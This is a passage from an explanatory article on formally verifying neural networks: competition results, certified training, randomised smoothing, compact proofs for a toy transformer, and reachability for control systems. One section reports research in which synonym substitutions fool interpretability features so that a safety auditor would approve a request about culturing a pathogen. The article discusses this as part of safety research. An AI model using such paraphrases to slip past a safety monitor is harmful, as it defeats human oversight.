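| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Same label near an image | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Image shows a car at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
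| VGG16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | Same label after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 500,000 times as many parameters as the quadrotor controller, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth of VGG16's parameters, but more than a third of their instances remained unresolved.

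Most of the tools failed on the smallest network. The property to be proved is stability, which means, roughly, that the controller always brings the aircraft back towards a resting state. To prove it, a verifier has to show that a quantity resembling energy keeps falling throughout a band of states, rather than only near a given example. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, and no other verifier proved any.

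The VGG16 result is real but narrow. It covers 18 properties of one network with 138 million parameters, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per property. The properties range from a change to a single pixel to changes across all 150,528 input values. The proofs apply only to the images chosen from the data, and even for those images, the properties at the single-pixel end cover a very small set of inputs.

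The vision transformers are much smaller than full-size ones. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and a vision transformer applies it to patches of an image. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, gave its two networks only two or three layers and three attention heads each, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks correctly classify 60% and 62% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes on which ordinary networks score well above 90%. Under the property to be verified, each colour value can change by 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

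Another verifier, ACT, is listed as proving all 200 transformer instances, but that figure needs confirmation. The benchmark's designers removed every image for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 instances, against α,β-CROWN's 127, and lost points for wrong answers on two other benchmarks. A tool with that record could be so far ahead on transformers, but it would be surprising.

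For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. A verifier could certify a larger share of all images than of this harder sample, so the percentages for image classifiers aren't estimates of how robust those classifiers are.

### Why a small network can be harder than a large one

One pass of bound propagation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network, which is manageable on a modern GPU. VGG16's parameters take up about half a gigabyte, and the GPU that most teams chose has 24 gigabytes of memory. Verification takes a long time mainly because there are many cases to check, and their number depends on how many units are undecided and how loose the bounds are.

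A larger perturbation radius leaves more units undecided and widens the range of each one, which makes the straight-line bounds looser. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 0.3 on the original image and the absolute values of its weights add up to 20. If every input can move by up to 2/255, the sum can move by at most 0.16, so the unit stays active and needs no case split. At 8/255, the sum can move by up to 0.63 and become negative, so the unit is undecided.

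On the MetaRoom benchmark, a small radius let α,β-CROWN decide 99 of 100 instances, on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. The networks classify objects in a room seen by a robot's camera. The instances cover only tiny camera movements, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, and most robots' cameras move more than that in use.

Input dimension matters because every input that can vary widens the range of the units it feeds. The weights of the unit above might add up to 20 because it has thousands of small ones, but if only five of its inputs could vary, its range would be tiny. With few inputs, a verifier can also split the input box directly. Cutting each of ACAS Xu's five input ranges into ten pieces gives 100,000 smaller boxes, which is manageable, but doing the same for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values gives 10^3,072.

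This is why the image generators in the table are manageable despite having up to 68 million parameters. A generator takes five numbers, the requested distance to a car and four that control the scenery, and these determine all of the thousands of pixels in the camera image it produces. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree.

The difficulty of verifying a property depends on how many inputs can vary, which may be far fewer than the network has. Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark of networks that use 400 to 800 sensor readings to predict how much longer an aircraft component will last. In its robustness properties, only 2 to 16 of those readings vary, though by as much as 40%. Seven verifiers solved all 62 instances. The VGG16 properties in which only one pixel varies are easier for the same reason. The network's first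 layer has about 3.2 million units, but each unit takes input from a patch of three by three pixels, so changing one pixel can affect at most 576 of them. The affected area grows in later layers, but most of the early network stays fixed.

The bounds get looser with depth because each layer's bounds are calculated from those of the layer before. If every layer made the ranges one and a half times too wide, they would be more than eleven times too wide after six layers. Optimising the bounds slows this growth but does not stop it.

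The type of operation matters too. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes it exactly linear in each, but attention in a transformer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If u and v each lie between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds on uv allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at u = v = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. Halving the ranges tightens these bounds, but no finite number of splits makes them exact.

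Traffic-sign networks with binary activations are an extreme example. Each activation jumps between −1 and 1, so a tiny change in its input can have a large effect. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the benchmark's 45 instances and did not resolve the other nine, and no verifier proved any of the 45.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The clearest evidence is Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen that rewrites a network to have more undecided units without changing the function it computes. Whether a given property holds stays the same, but it becomes harder to prove. In the 2026 benchmark, which mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, PyRAT solved 94, and a newer tool called Bright solved 82. Conversely, a network can be made easier to verify by training it to have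 tight bounds from the start.

### Training a network to be provable

Ordinary training computes a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answer is on each example, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Certified training* uses the loss at the worst point that a verifier cannot rule out. In its simplest form, interval-bound training, each step goes like this:

1. Put a box around a training image, for example by letting every colour value move by 2/255.
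2. Use interval propagation to get a lower and an upper limit for each class score.
3. Take the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others, and compute the loss as if these were the network's actual scores.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce that loss.

If the correct class still has the highest score in step 3, the intervals prove that the label is the same throughout the box. Interval propagation takes about twice as long as running the network, so it is fast enough to repeat at every training step. Tighter bounds would make training much slower.

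The drawback is that training also penalises the network for slack in the bounds, even when its actual outputs are within the limit. For example, the network h from the previous section never exceeds 1, but its interval bound is 2. If training requires an interval bound of at most 1, one way to meet the requirement is to halve h everywhere. This also lowers the true maximum to 0.5, so half of the permitted range goes unused. In a large classifier, the same penalty shrinks weights and pushes units into one fixed state. This makes the network easier to verify, but it can represent fewer distinctions between images and makes more mistakes on ordinary ones.

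Current methods relax the pressure. A method called MTL-IBP mixes two losses:

loss = (1 − w) · (loss on an attacked image) + w · (interval loss).

The attacked image is a real input that an attack found in the box, so the first term only penalises errors the network actually makes. Setting w = 1 gives pure interval-bound training. A small w gives better accuracy, but the intervals are often too loose to prove anything, and a verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to do the proof afterwards by branch and bound.

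Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the networks for a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, and he describes the results as state of the art. The *certified accuracy* of a network is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the label can't change within the radius. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for CIFAR-10, from 10,000 test images per network and up to 1,000 seconds per image:

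| Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At a radius of 2/255, the best network is proved robust on about two thirds of the test images and mislabels about one in six. At 8/255, a change most people would barely notice, it is proved robust on about a third and mislabels more than 40%. Very few applications could accept that error rate in exchange for a robustness proof.

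The wide network at 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. This may be an artefact of the time limit rather than the usual trade-off between the two measures. If every unanswered image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so it is not yet known which is more robust.

More computing time would settle some of these cases, but the runs that time out already use a lot of it. Across six networks, including two for TinyImageNet, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs hit the limit of 1,000 seconds, which amounts to about 35 days of verifier time without a result. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, since better networks are of limited use if the proofs take too long to compute.

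Timeouts are rarer at the larger radius, although a larger radius makes a given network harder to verify. This is probably because the networks are different. Training for 8/255 has to rely more on the interval loss, and produces networks that are less accurate and easier to analyse.

The benchmark contains 60 instances, ten from each of six networks. In Kaulen's runs, α,β-CROWN solved four of each network's ten instances within 100 seconds and three more within 1,000 seconds, and timed out on the other three. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN proved 27 of the 60 instances and refuted 11. PyRAT, which had been perfect on ACAS Xu, decided 16.

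### Randomised smoothing

The methods described so far analyse the network's internals, so they work poorly when the network is deep or contains operations that are hard to analyse. *Randomised smoothing* only requires running the network. It replaces the classifier f with a new classifier g that is stable by design. Given an image x, g returns the class that f would return most often over all possible noisy copies of x. Each copy is made by adding random noise to every value in x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

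Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common class A on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g returns A for every image within a distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line kind, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

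The formula follows from asking how much damage a shift can do. If an attacker moves the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the new cloud overlaps the old one. The probability of A falls most when a flat boundary, at right angles to the shift, separates the inputs that f labels A from the rest. In that case it drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), and no other arrangement can make it drop further. By the same argument, the runner-up's probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two are equal when

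Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ = Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ,

and solving for d gives R. Nothing in the argument depends on the structure of f, which could have any number of layers.

Suppose σ = 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and f returns "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" on the other 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change one colour value by 0.64 without changing g's answer. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same change moves each value by only about 3/255. Over the 150,528 values of a VGG16 image, it moves each by less than 0.5/255. These radii aren't directly comparable with the box radii in the table above, because a ball and a box are different sets of images.

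The true pA and pB are unknown, since nobody can run f on every possible noisy copy. In practice one takes a small sample to guess which class is A, then a large fresh sample to find a lower limit for pA that holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. 1 minus that limit serves as an upper limit for pB. If f labels 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat", the lower limit for pA is about 0.897 and R shrinks from 0.64 to 0.63.

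Sampling becomes the limiting factor when someone wants a large radius. Even if f returns A every single time, n samples can't show that pA is exactly 1. At 99.9% confidence the best possible radius is about 2.5σ with 1,000 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. Each further increase takes about ten times as many runs of the network and gains less. At a millisecond per run, one certificate with 100,000 samples takes 100 seconds, and certifying 10,000 test images takes more than eleven days. (GPUs process many copies at once, which helps.)

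The confidence level means that, for a given image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the sample was misleading and the stated radius is too large. Otherwise the guarantee covers every image within the radius, including any chosen by an attacker. Over 10,000 certificates, up to ten can be expected to rest on a misleading sample. A proof by branch and bound carries no such risk of sampling error.

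The certificate also applies only to g, and f may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation of the same image. Using the guarantee in practice therefore requires deploying g, which means running f on many noisy copies of the image for every prediction and accepting a small chance that the vote is wrong or too close to call. A larger σ increases the radius for given probabilities, but it also hides detail in the image, so f makes more mistakes and pA falls. Engineers usually train f on noisy images to limit these mistakes, but they still have to trade accuracy against the radius over which g is stable.

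## Proofs about whole input distributions and language models

A robustness certificate for an image classifier covers only images close to one given image. Even 10,000 certificates leave nearly all possible images uncovered.

Statistics can fill part of the gap between proofs about individual images and claims about the whole distribution. If a verifier certifies 66% of a random sample of 10,000 test images, then about 66% of new images from the same source would also pass, give or take a percentage point. But this is an estimate, like any test score, and it no longer holds if the new images come from a different source.

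Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a statement about all inputs at once. It has the form

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D.

Here M is the trained network, t is an input and l is its correct answer. D is a probability distribution over such pairs, f is a score, and E stands for the average over D. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the theorem puts a lower limit b on the network's accuracy. Proving b = 0 takes no work and is worthless. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but usually takes far too long. A useful proof establishes a limit above 0 with less computation than running every input.

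### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, input sequences to cover, and D makes them all equally likely. Each transformer is tiny, with one layer and a single attention head (the part that moves information between positions in a sequence), and represents a number as a vector of 32 values. On average, the transformers get 99.92% of sequences right.

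That figure is exact because there are few enough four-number sequences to try them all. This brute-force check counts as a proof and takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. But each additional number means 64 times as many sequences, so brute force on 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues used *mechanistic interpretability*, which means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. They found that the transformers use a simple algorithm. The attention head gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by one, so a 41 gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a 40, and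 about 40 times as much as a 38. The head then raises each number's output score in proportion to its weight, so the model outputs the largest number.

The other parts of the network have little effect on accuracy. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention score to zero, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

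### How understanding the mechanism shortens the proof

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain calculation never returns a number above the true accuracy of any transformer in a given class, whatever its weights. The second is a run of that calculation on the weights of one particular transformer. The theorem is short compared with the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation.

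The *cubic* proof by Gross and colleagues uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the sequence (5, 20, 41, 30), for which the correct answer is 41. The last number, 30, has a special role because the transformer computes its answer at the last position. Suppose the transformer answers correctly when the first two numbers are both 5, as in (5, 5, 41, 30), and when they are both 20, as in (20, 20, 41, 30). A mixture of 5 and 20 has an effect somewhere between those two, so it can't produce a wrong answer either. Gross and colleagues prove a version of this for one-layer, attention-only transformers. The calculation then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, allowing for the worst order in which they could appear.

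The number of checks grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here, and much more slowly with sequence length. The calculation takes about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Most of the missing 4.6 percentage points come from sequences that the transformers get right but the calculation can't confirm.

Average accuracy doesn't show where the errors are. A guarantee of 95.3% would still hold if a transformer failed on every sequence whose largest number is 28 or less, because those are only 4.2% of all sequences. A robustness proof covers far fewer inputs, but it holds for every one of them.

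Shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. If all the other numbers are well below the largest, they get very little weight, so the proof checks only the one that would interfere most with the right answer. If the transformer passes, it passes for all the small numbers, but if it fails, the proof counts all of them as wrong, although most would have been right. Such a *sub-cubic* proof takes about two million (2^21) operations and guarantees 70.2% accuracy, well above the 1.6% expected from random guessing.

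The table compares the proofs for sequences of four and 20 numbers, with results averaged over the trained transformers. The "mean+diff" trick, described below, combines two bounds.

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Accuracy guaranteed | Operations, 20 numbers | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^148 | not run (99.5% estimated by sampling) |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^29 | 88.4% |
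| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^24 | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic without "mean+diff" | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^24 | 48.6% |

The paper's most impressive results are for 20 numbers, where brute force is infeasible but the cubic proof finishes in under two minutes. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of which combine different shortcuts in the sub-cubic proof.

### What happens to the parts nobody understands

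Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by *ablation*. They replace the parts of the network that the explanation ignores with zeros or averages, and check that the network still works. A proof must hold for the real network, where those parts may have other values, so it has to assume whichever values would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call this *pessimal ablation*.

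The accuracy lost this way depends on how much information the prover has. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on a quantity y. They contribute 10 and 0 when y is 0, and 0 and 10 when y is 1, so the total is always 10. But minimising each part separately gives 0 + 0 = 0, because it uses y = 1 for the first part and y = 0 for the second. The same error arose when interval propagation treated two ReLU units as independent.

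Now suppose the second part is also known to depend strongly on y and only slightly on another quantity z. The calculation can move the second part's average over z into the first minimisation, where both contributions use the same y. The resulting bound is 10, less only the small variation with z. For four numbers, this "mean+diff" trick raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

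The guarantee is just as sensitive to other shortcuts. The transformer has a minor route that carries the last number directly to the output, bypassing attention. When Gross and colleagues simplified this route and used a standard bound on the error, the guarantee covered only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. A bound that tracks the differences between output scores, which alone determine the answer, took about as many operations and restored the guarantee to 63.3%.

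This treatment works poorly for some errors. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the product is very close to one simple pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number. The strongest component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next one. Each of the four matrices is also close to a simple pattern, with a small remainder. But if the calculation bounds the four remainders separately, it must allow for them reinforcing one another. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

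A thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.3, but if every sign agrees they add up to 10. A proof has to use 10 unless it can show why the signs don't all agree. If the same thing happens in the next layer, a bound that was 30 times too loose becomes 900 times too loose. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

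They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones based on the typical case. This would give up soundness, and it would be risky wherever the errors are correlated, for example because an attacker chose the input.

### A step forward or a negative result

Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. They measure understanding by how few free numbers someone would still need to describe a transformer's behaviour if the explanation is right. Brute force, which uses no explanation, leaves about 2^30, one for each possible answer on each sequence. The cubic proof leaves 2^14 and the sub-cubic one 2^13.

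They also find that bounds are tighter when the explanation is closer to what the network computes. The evidence is only suggestive. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the fit of the explanation accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness. They acknowledge that the task is a toy, that the proofs led to no important new insights, and that nobody found an efficient way to bound the copying step without multiplying out its matrices. They consider it an open question whether the approach can work on large models, and think the answer depends mostly on whether interpretability can.

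The LessWrong post *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* is harsher. It calls the paper "approximately a negative result" and describes it as the last chance to verify neural networks formally in time to matter. The post's author is almost certainly Quinn Dougherty. The post mentions that its author rebranded the newsletter on Guaranteed Safe AI, and Dougherty announced an edition of that newsletter on the mailing list *Guaranteed Safe AI*. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) opens with the newsletter's change of name.

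If so, Dougherty had changed his mind. In *July 2024 Welcome Edition* (Dougherty, 2024), he wrote that the same work "seems like a big leap forward". He noted that no proof assistant had checked the theorems, but doubted that such a check would add much.

The later post argues that proofs about real transformers would take too much computation, because even for a toy problem the computation needed is barely sub-cubic in the width of the network. But the cubic growth the paper reports is in the size of the vocabulary, not the width. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The cube of that is about 10^14, which is roughly the number of operations brute force took on the toy task, and a modern GPU can manage it.

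The verdict still seems right for large models, though for a different reason. Checking three numbers at a time works because the task is to find a maximum and the network has only one attention layer. Nobody has a similar reduction for ordinary language tasks in a network with dozens of layers. Where the prover doesn't understand how the network works, it must either accept a bound near zero or use something close to brute force.

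The post also dismisses the idea of applying formal methods to the learned component itself. In contrast, Singh and Chawla argue in *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* that formal methods can prove safety properties of trained models and guide their training. The results on small networks partly support them, but those networks are far from a current language model.

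### Verifying an interpretation of GPT-2

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* also criticizes developers of automated verifiers for not adapting them to transformers seriously enough. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) do apply such a verifier to parts of a real language model, but their proofs concern explanations of the model rather than its answers.

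Individual units in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a stand-in network with many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time, and label each feature based on the inputs that activate it. A *sparse autoencoder* reconstructs the model's internal values at some layer, while a *transcoder* reproduces what one block of the model computes. The labels describe the stand-in, so they are informative about the model only if the stand-in and the model agree.

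Ladner and Althoff first tested this with paraphrases. In their main example, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features whose labels match that topic, and a safety auditor who reads the labels would refuse the request. After a small synonym substitution, the labels of the strongest features describe workplace culture instead, and the auditor would approve the request.

They ran such attacks on stand-ins for five families of models with up to about two billion parameters, and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. They measured overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, changing one word reduced the overlap to 0.27 in the worst layer (eight or nine shared features), and a full rephrasing reduced it to 0.05 (about two). The other eight stand-ins were more stable, with worst-layer overlaps between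 0.37 and 0.70 for one word and between 0.12 and 0.38 for a full rephrasing. These are the worst cases the attacks found, and there may be worse ones.

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Ladner and Althoff report that its next-token prediction changes on 21% of the one-word paraphrases, so an accurate stand-in's prediction would have to change on those too.

The formal part therefore asks how far the stand-in can differ from the model. For a transcoder, the verifier runs the model's block and the transcoder side by side as one larger network and subtracts their outputs. The transcoder is *δ-equivalent* to the block on a set of internal values H if

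|block(h) − transcoder(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for all h in H.

A binary search that runs the verifier at each step finds a small δ that the verifier can prove is an upper bound on the difference. The largest difference an attack finds is a lower bound, so the true worst difference lies between the two.

On GPT-2, the verifier could prove a bound below 1 for the typical test sentence at layer 1 of the sparse autoencoder. This isn't a small error, because paraphrasing a sentence changes the model's own internal values by a similar amount. In later layers the gap grows so large that Ladner and Althoff doubt the features still have a meaningful interpretation. Loose bounds can't fully explain this growth, since the differences that the attacks found also grow.

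Training the stand-in with the verifier's bounds in the loss, much as in certified training, cut the proven difference at layer 6 by about 90%, but it also left only 14 features active on average, 81% fewer than before. Even then, the verifier could prove survival under every change in the set for only two or three of the top 20 features.

The verifier involves no sampling error, and GPT-2 is much larger than the toy transformers, with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. But each proof covers only one layer and doesn't extend to the text GPT-2 generates. Ideally, H would contain every value that can reach the layer from any allowed combination of synonyms. Verifiers can't yet propagate such a set through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff construct H separately at each layer from the internal values that adversarial sentences produce there and all the points between them. A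 sentence they did not include could still produce values outside H.

### Bounds on what a model will answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program that runs it usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to a single given prompt obeys a rule. The rule must be one that a program can check on a finished response.

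The verifier builds a tree of partial responses, starting from the empty response. Each run of the model extends one partial response by every possible next token, with its probability. When a response is finished, its probability is added to the lower limit if it obeys the rule and subtracted from the upper limit if it doesn't. The gap between the two limits is the total probability of the unfinished responses.

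Suppose the rule is that the answer must be exactly "Yes" or "No".

1. Before any run, the probability lies between 0 and 1.
2. The first run gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6, "No" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. None of these is finished, so the limits don't move.
3. After "Yes", the model stops with probability 0.8, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the lower limit. It adds a full stop with probability 0.1.
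4. After "No", it also stops with probability 0.8, which adds 0.24.
5. After "Yes" with a full stop, it ends half the time. That breaks the rule, and the upper limit falls by 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03.

After four runs, the probability of a valid answer is between 0.72 and 0.97. More runs can only narrow this interval. Whenever the verifier stops, the interval is certain to contain the true probability, whereas an estimate from sampled responses holds only at some confidence level. The method needs only the model's next-token probabilities, so the model's size affects how long each run takes but not whether the interval is valid.

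The number of runs depends on how widely the probability is spread across responses. In a response of 100 tokens where the most likely token has probability 0.9 at every step, the most likely response has probability 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Settling 90% of the probability would require about 34,000 finished responses if all were that likely, and it requires many more because the others are less likely. The method therefore suits short answers, or models that are nearly certain of every token.

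For long answers, sampling is more practical but its guarantee is weaker. If 1,000 independent responses all obey the rule, we have 99.9% confidence that the model breaks it less than 0.7% of the time. The same calculation works for a family of prompts, such as one question with different names filled in, if each trial also draws the prompt at random. The bound then applies to the average over the family, so one name could still produce a bad answer every time.

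### Why language is harder than images

Unlike a pixel, a word can't change by a small amount. A sentence of 20 words with five possible choices for each has 5^20 versions, about 95 trillion. Ladner and Althoff avoid listing them by converting each word to its vector and taking all the points between the vectors of its synonyms. A verifier can handle this continuous set, but most of its points don't correspond to any word, so a property may fail at a point that no sentence produces. The set also excludes paraphrases that change the word order.

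Attention is harder to bound than ReLU units, as the small vision transformers in the verification competition showed. Its softmax adds exponentials and a division, and it compares tokens in pairs, so a text of 1,000 tokens involves up to a million comparisons in each head.

A language model adds each token it generates to the input for the next one. A proof about a whole response must therefore cover every sequence of tokens the model could generate. Softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, so sampling can produce any sentence unless the program that runs the model discards unlikely tokens. Without that filtering, a verifier can prove only that the probability of a given sentence is small.

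The theorem that Gross and colleagues prove also requires a formula for the input distribution D. This takes one line when the inputs are four random numbers, but nobody has a formula for the prompts that people will send to a chatbot. An average over last year's prompts may not apply to next year's, or to prompts from someone trying to cause harm.

Finally, a program must be able to compute both the score f and the rule in *BEAVER*. A program can check whether an answer is valid computer-readable data or contains a forbidden word, but it can't tell from the text alone whether the answer is honest, because that depends on how the answer relates to what the model represents as true. An engineer could use a second language model to judge honesty, but as with the second network that recognises stop signs, the guarantee would be only as reliable as that model's judgements. *Beliefs about formal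 methods and AI safety* argues more broadly that a system under enough pressure to satisfy a formal version of human values would find ways to exploit that version.

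## Proofs about networks that control physical systems

The properties proved about ACAS Xu each concern a single call to the network. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. A network could pass all of them and still guide an aircraft into a collision over the course of half a minute, because each advisory changes the inputs to the next call.

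Let x_t be the state of the system at step t, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. The network π turns this state into a control, and the physical system, which engineers call the *plant*, moves to

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)) = g(x_t).

A useful proof has to cover repeated applications of g, not just π. It therefore needs f, a formula for how the plant moves, which is the environment model here.

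### Following a set of states through time

A simulation follows one starting state, while *reachability analysis* follows a whole set of them. In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), an earlier paper, the procedure goes like this:

1. Cut the state space into small boxes, called cells, and mark the ones in which the system could start.
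2. For each marked cell, use a network verifier to find every control that the network could output somewhere in the cell.
3. Use f to bound where the plant could be one step later, for any state in the cell and any of those controls.
4. Mark every cell that this region touches. These cells replace the old marked set.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop with a failure if an unsafe cell is ever marked.

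The marked set contains every state the modelled system can reach, so the method is sound. It also contains states the system can't reach, and the next step starts from those too.

Suppose the state is a single number x, the plant moves to x + u, and the controller outputs u = −x/2. The state then halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analysis that adds the two ranges gives a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001.

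Small cells help, because a narrow range of states allows only a narrow range of controls. For x between 0.9 and 1, the same arithmetic puts the next state between 0.4 and 0.55, close to the true range of 0.45 to 0.5. With cells of width 0.1, the marked set shrinks, but it stops shrinking a few cells from zero because the cells there lead back to themselves.

Julian and Kochenderfer had this problem with a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They kept dividing the cells that led back to themselves and ended up with 341,523 cells for only two state variables. They could then prove that the car always gets out, even if a disturbance changes the engine's force by up to 25% of full throttle. In simulations with the worst disturbance, the car got out as long as the change was below 50%. Over-approximation accounts for at least part of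 that gap.

The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does when a verifier splits an input box. Newer tools therefore mostly carry forward a few flexible shapes, whose formulas record how the current state depends on the initial one. This keeps much of the connection between x and u that adding ranges discards.

### Five seconds behind a braking car

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for tools that verify physical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand units.

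In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car starts 79 to 100 metres behind another, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The car in front is travelling at 32 to 32.2 metres per second when it begins to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. The tools had to prove that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the initial speed, which is a stricter requirement than avoiding a collision. All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

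The proof covers infinitely many starting states, but they are all very similar. The braking in this scenario is roughly a quarter as hard as an emergency stop. By the benchmark's equations, the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second when the five seconds end, and the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

Some benchmarks have several versions, which makes 23 problems in total. Together, the tools proved 14 and found violations in seven. The other two, spacecraft docking and a pole balanced on a cart, are still open in their full form. For some of the problems, this table gives the time each tool took to find a proof. "Open" means the tool reached no verdict, and a dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

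| System | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | open |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum | 1 s | open | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | open |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | open | – | – | open |
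| Pole on a cart | 10 s | smaller set only, 227 s | open | – | – |

The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 control steps, compared with 50 for cruise control, and each step can add error. CORA succeeded only when the range of every starting variable was cut to 40% of its width. In the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set "explodes" over the 40 seconds. The safety rule is also awkward because its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. JuliaReach could prove that the rule held when the range of starting speeds was halved.

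The way a network is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. The two navigation networks are the same size and perform the same task, but one learned from single states and the other from small sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times faster. As with certified training for image classifiers, doing more work during training leaves less for the verifier.

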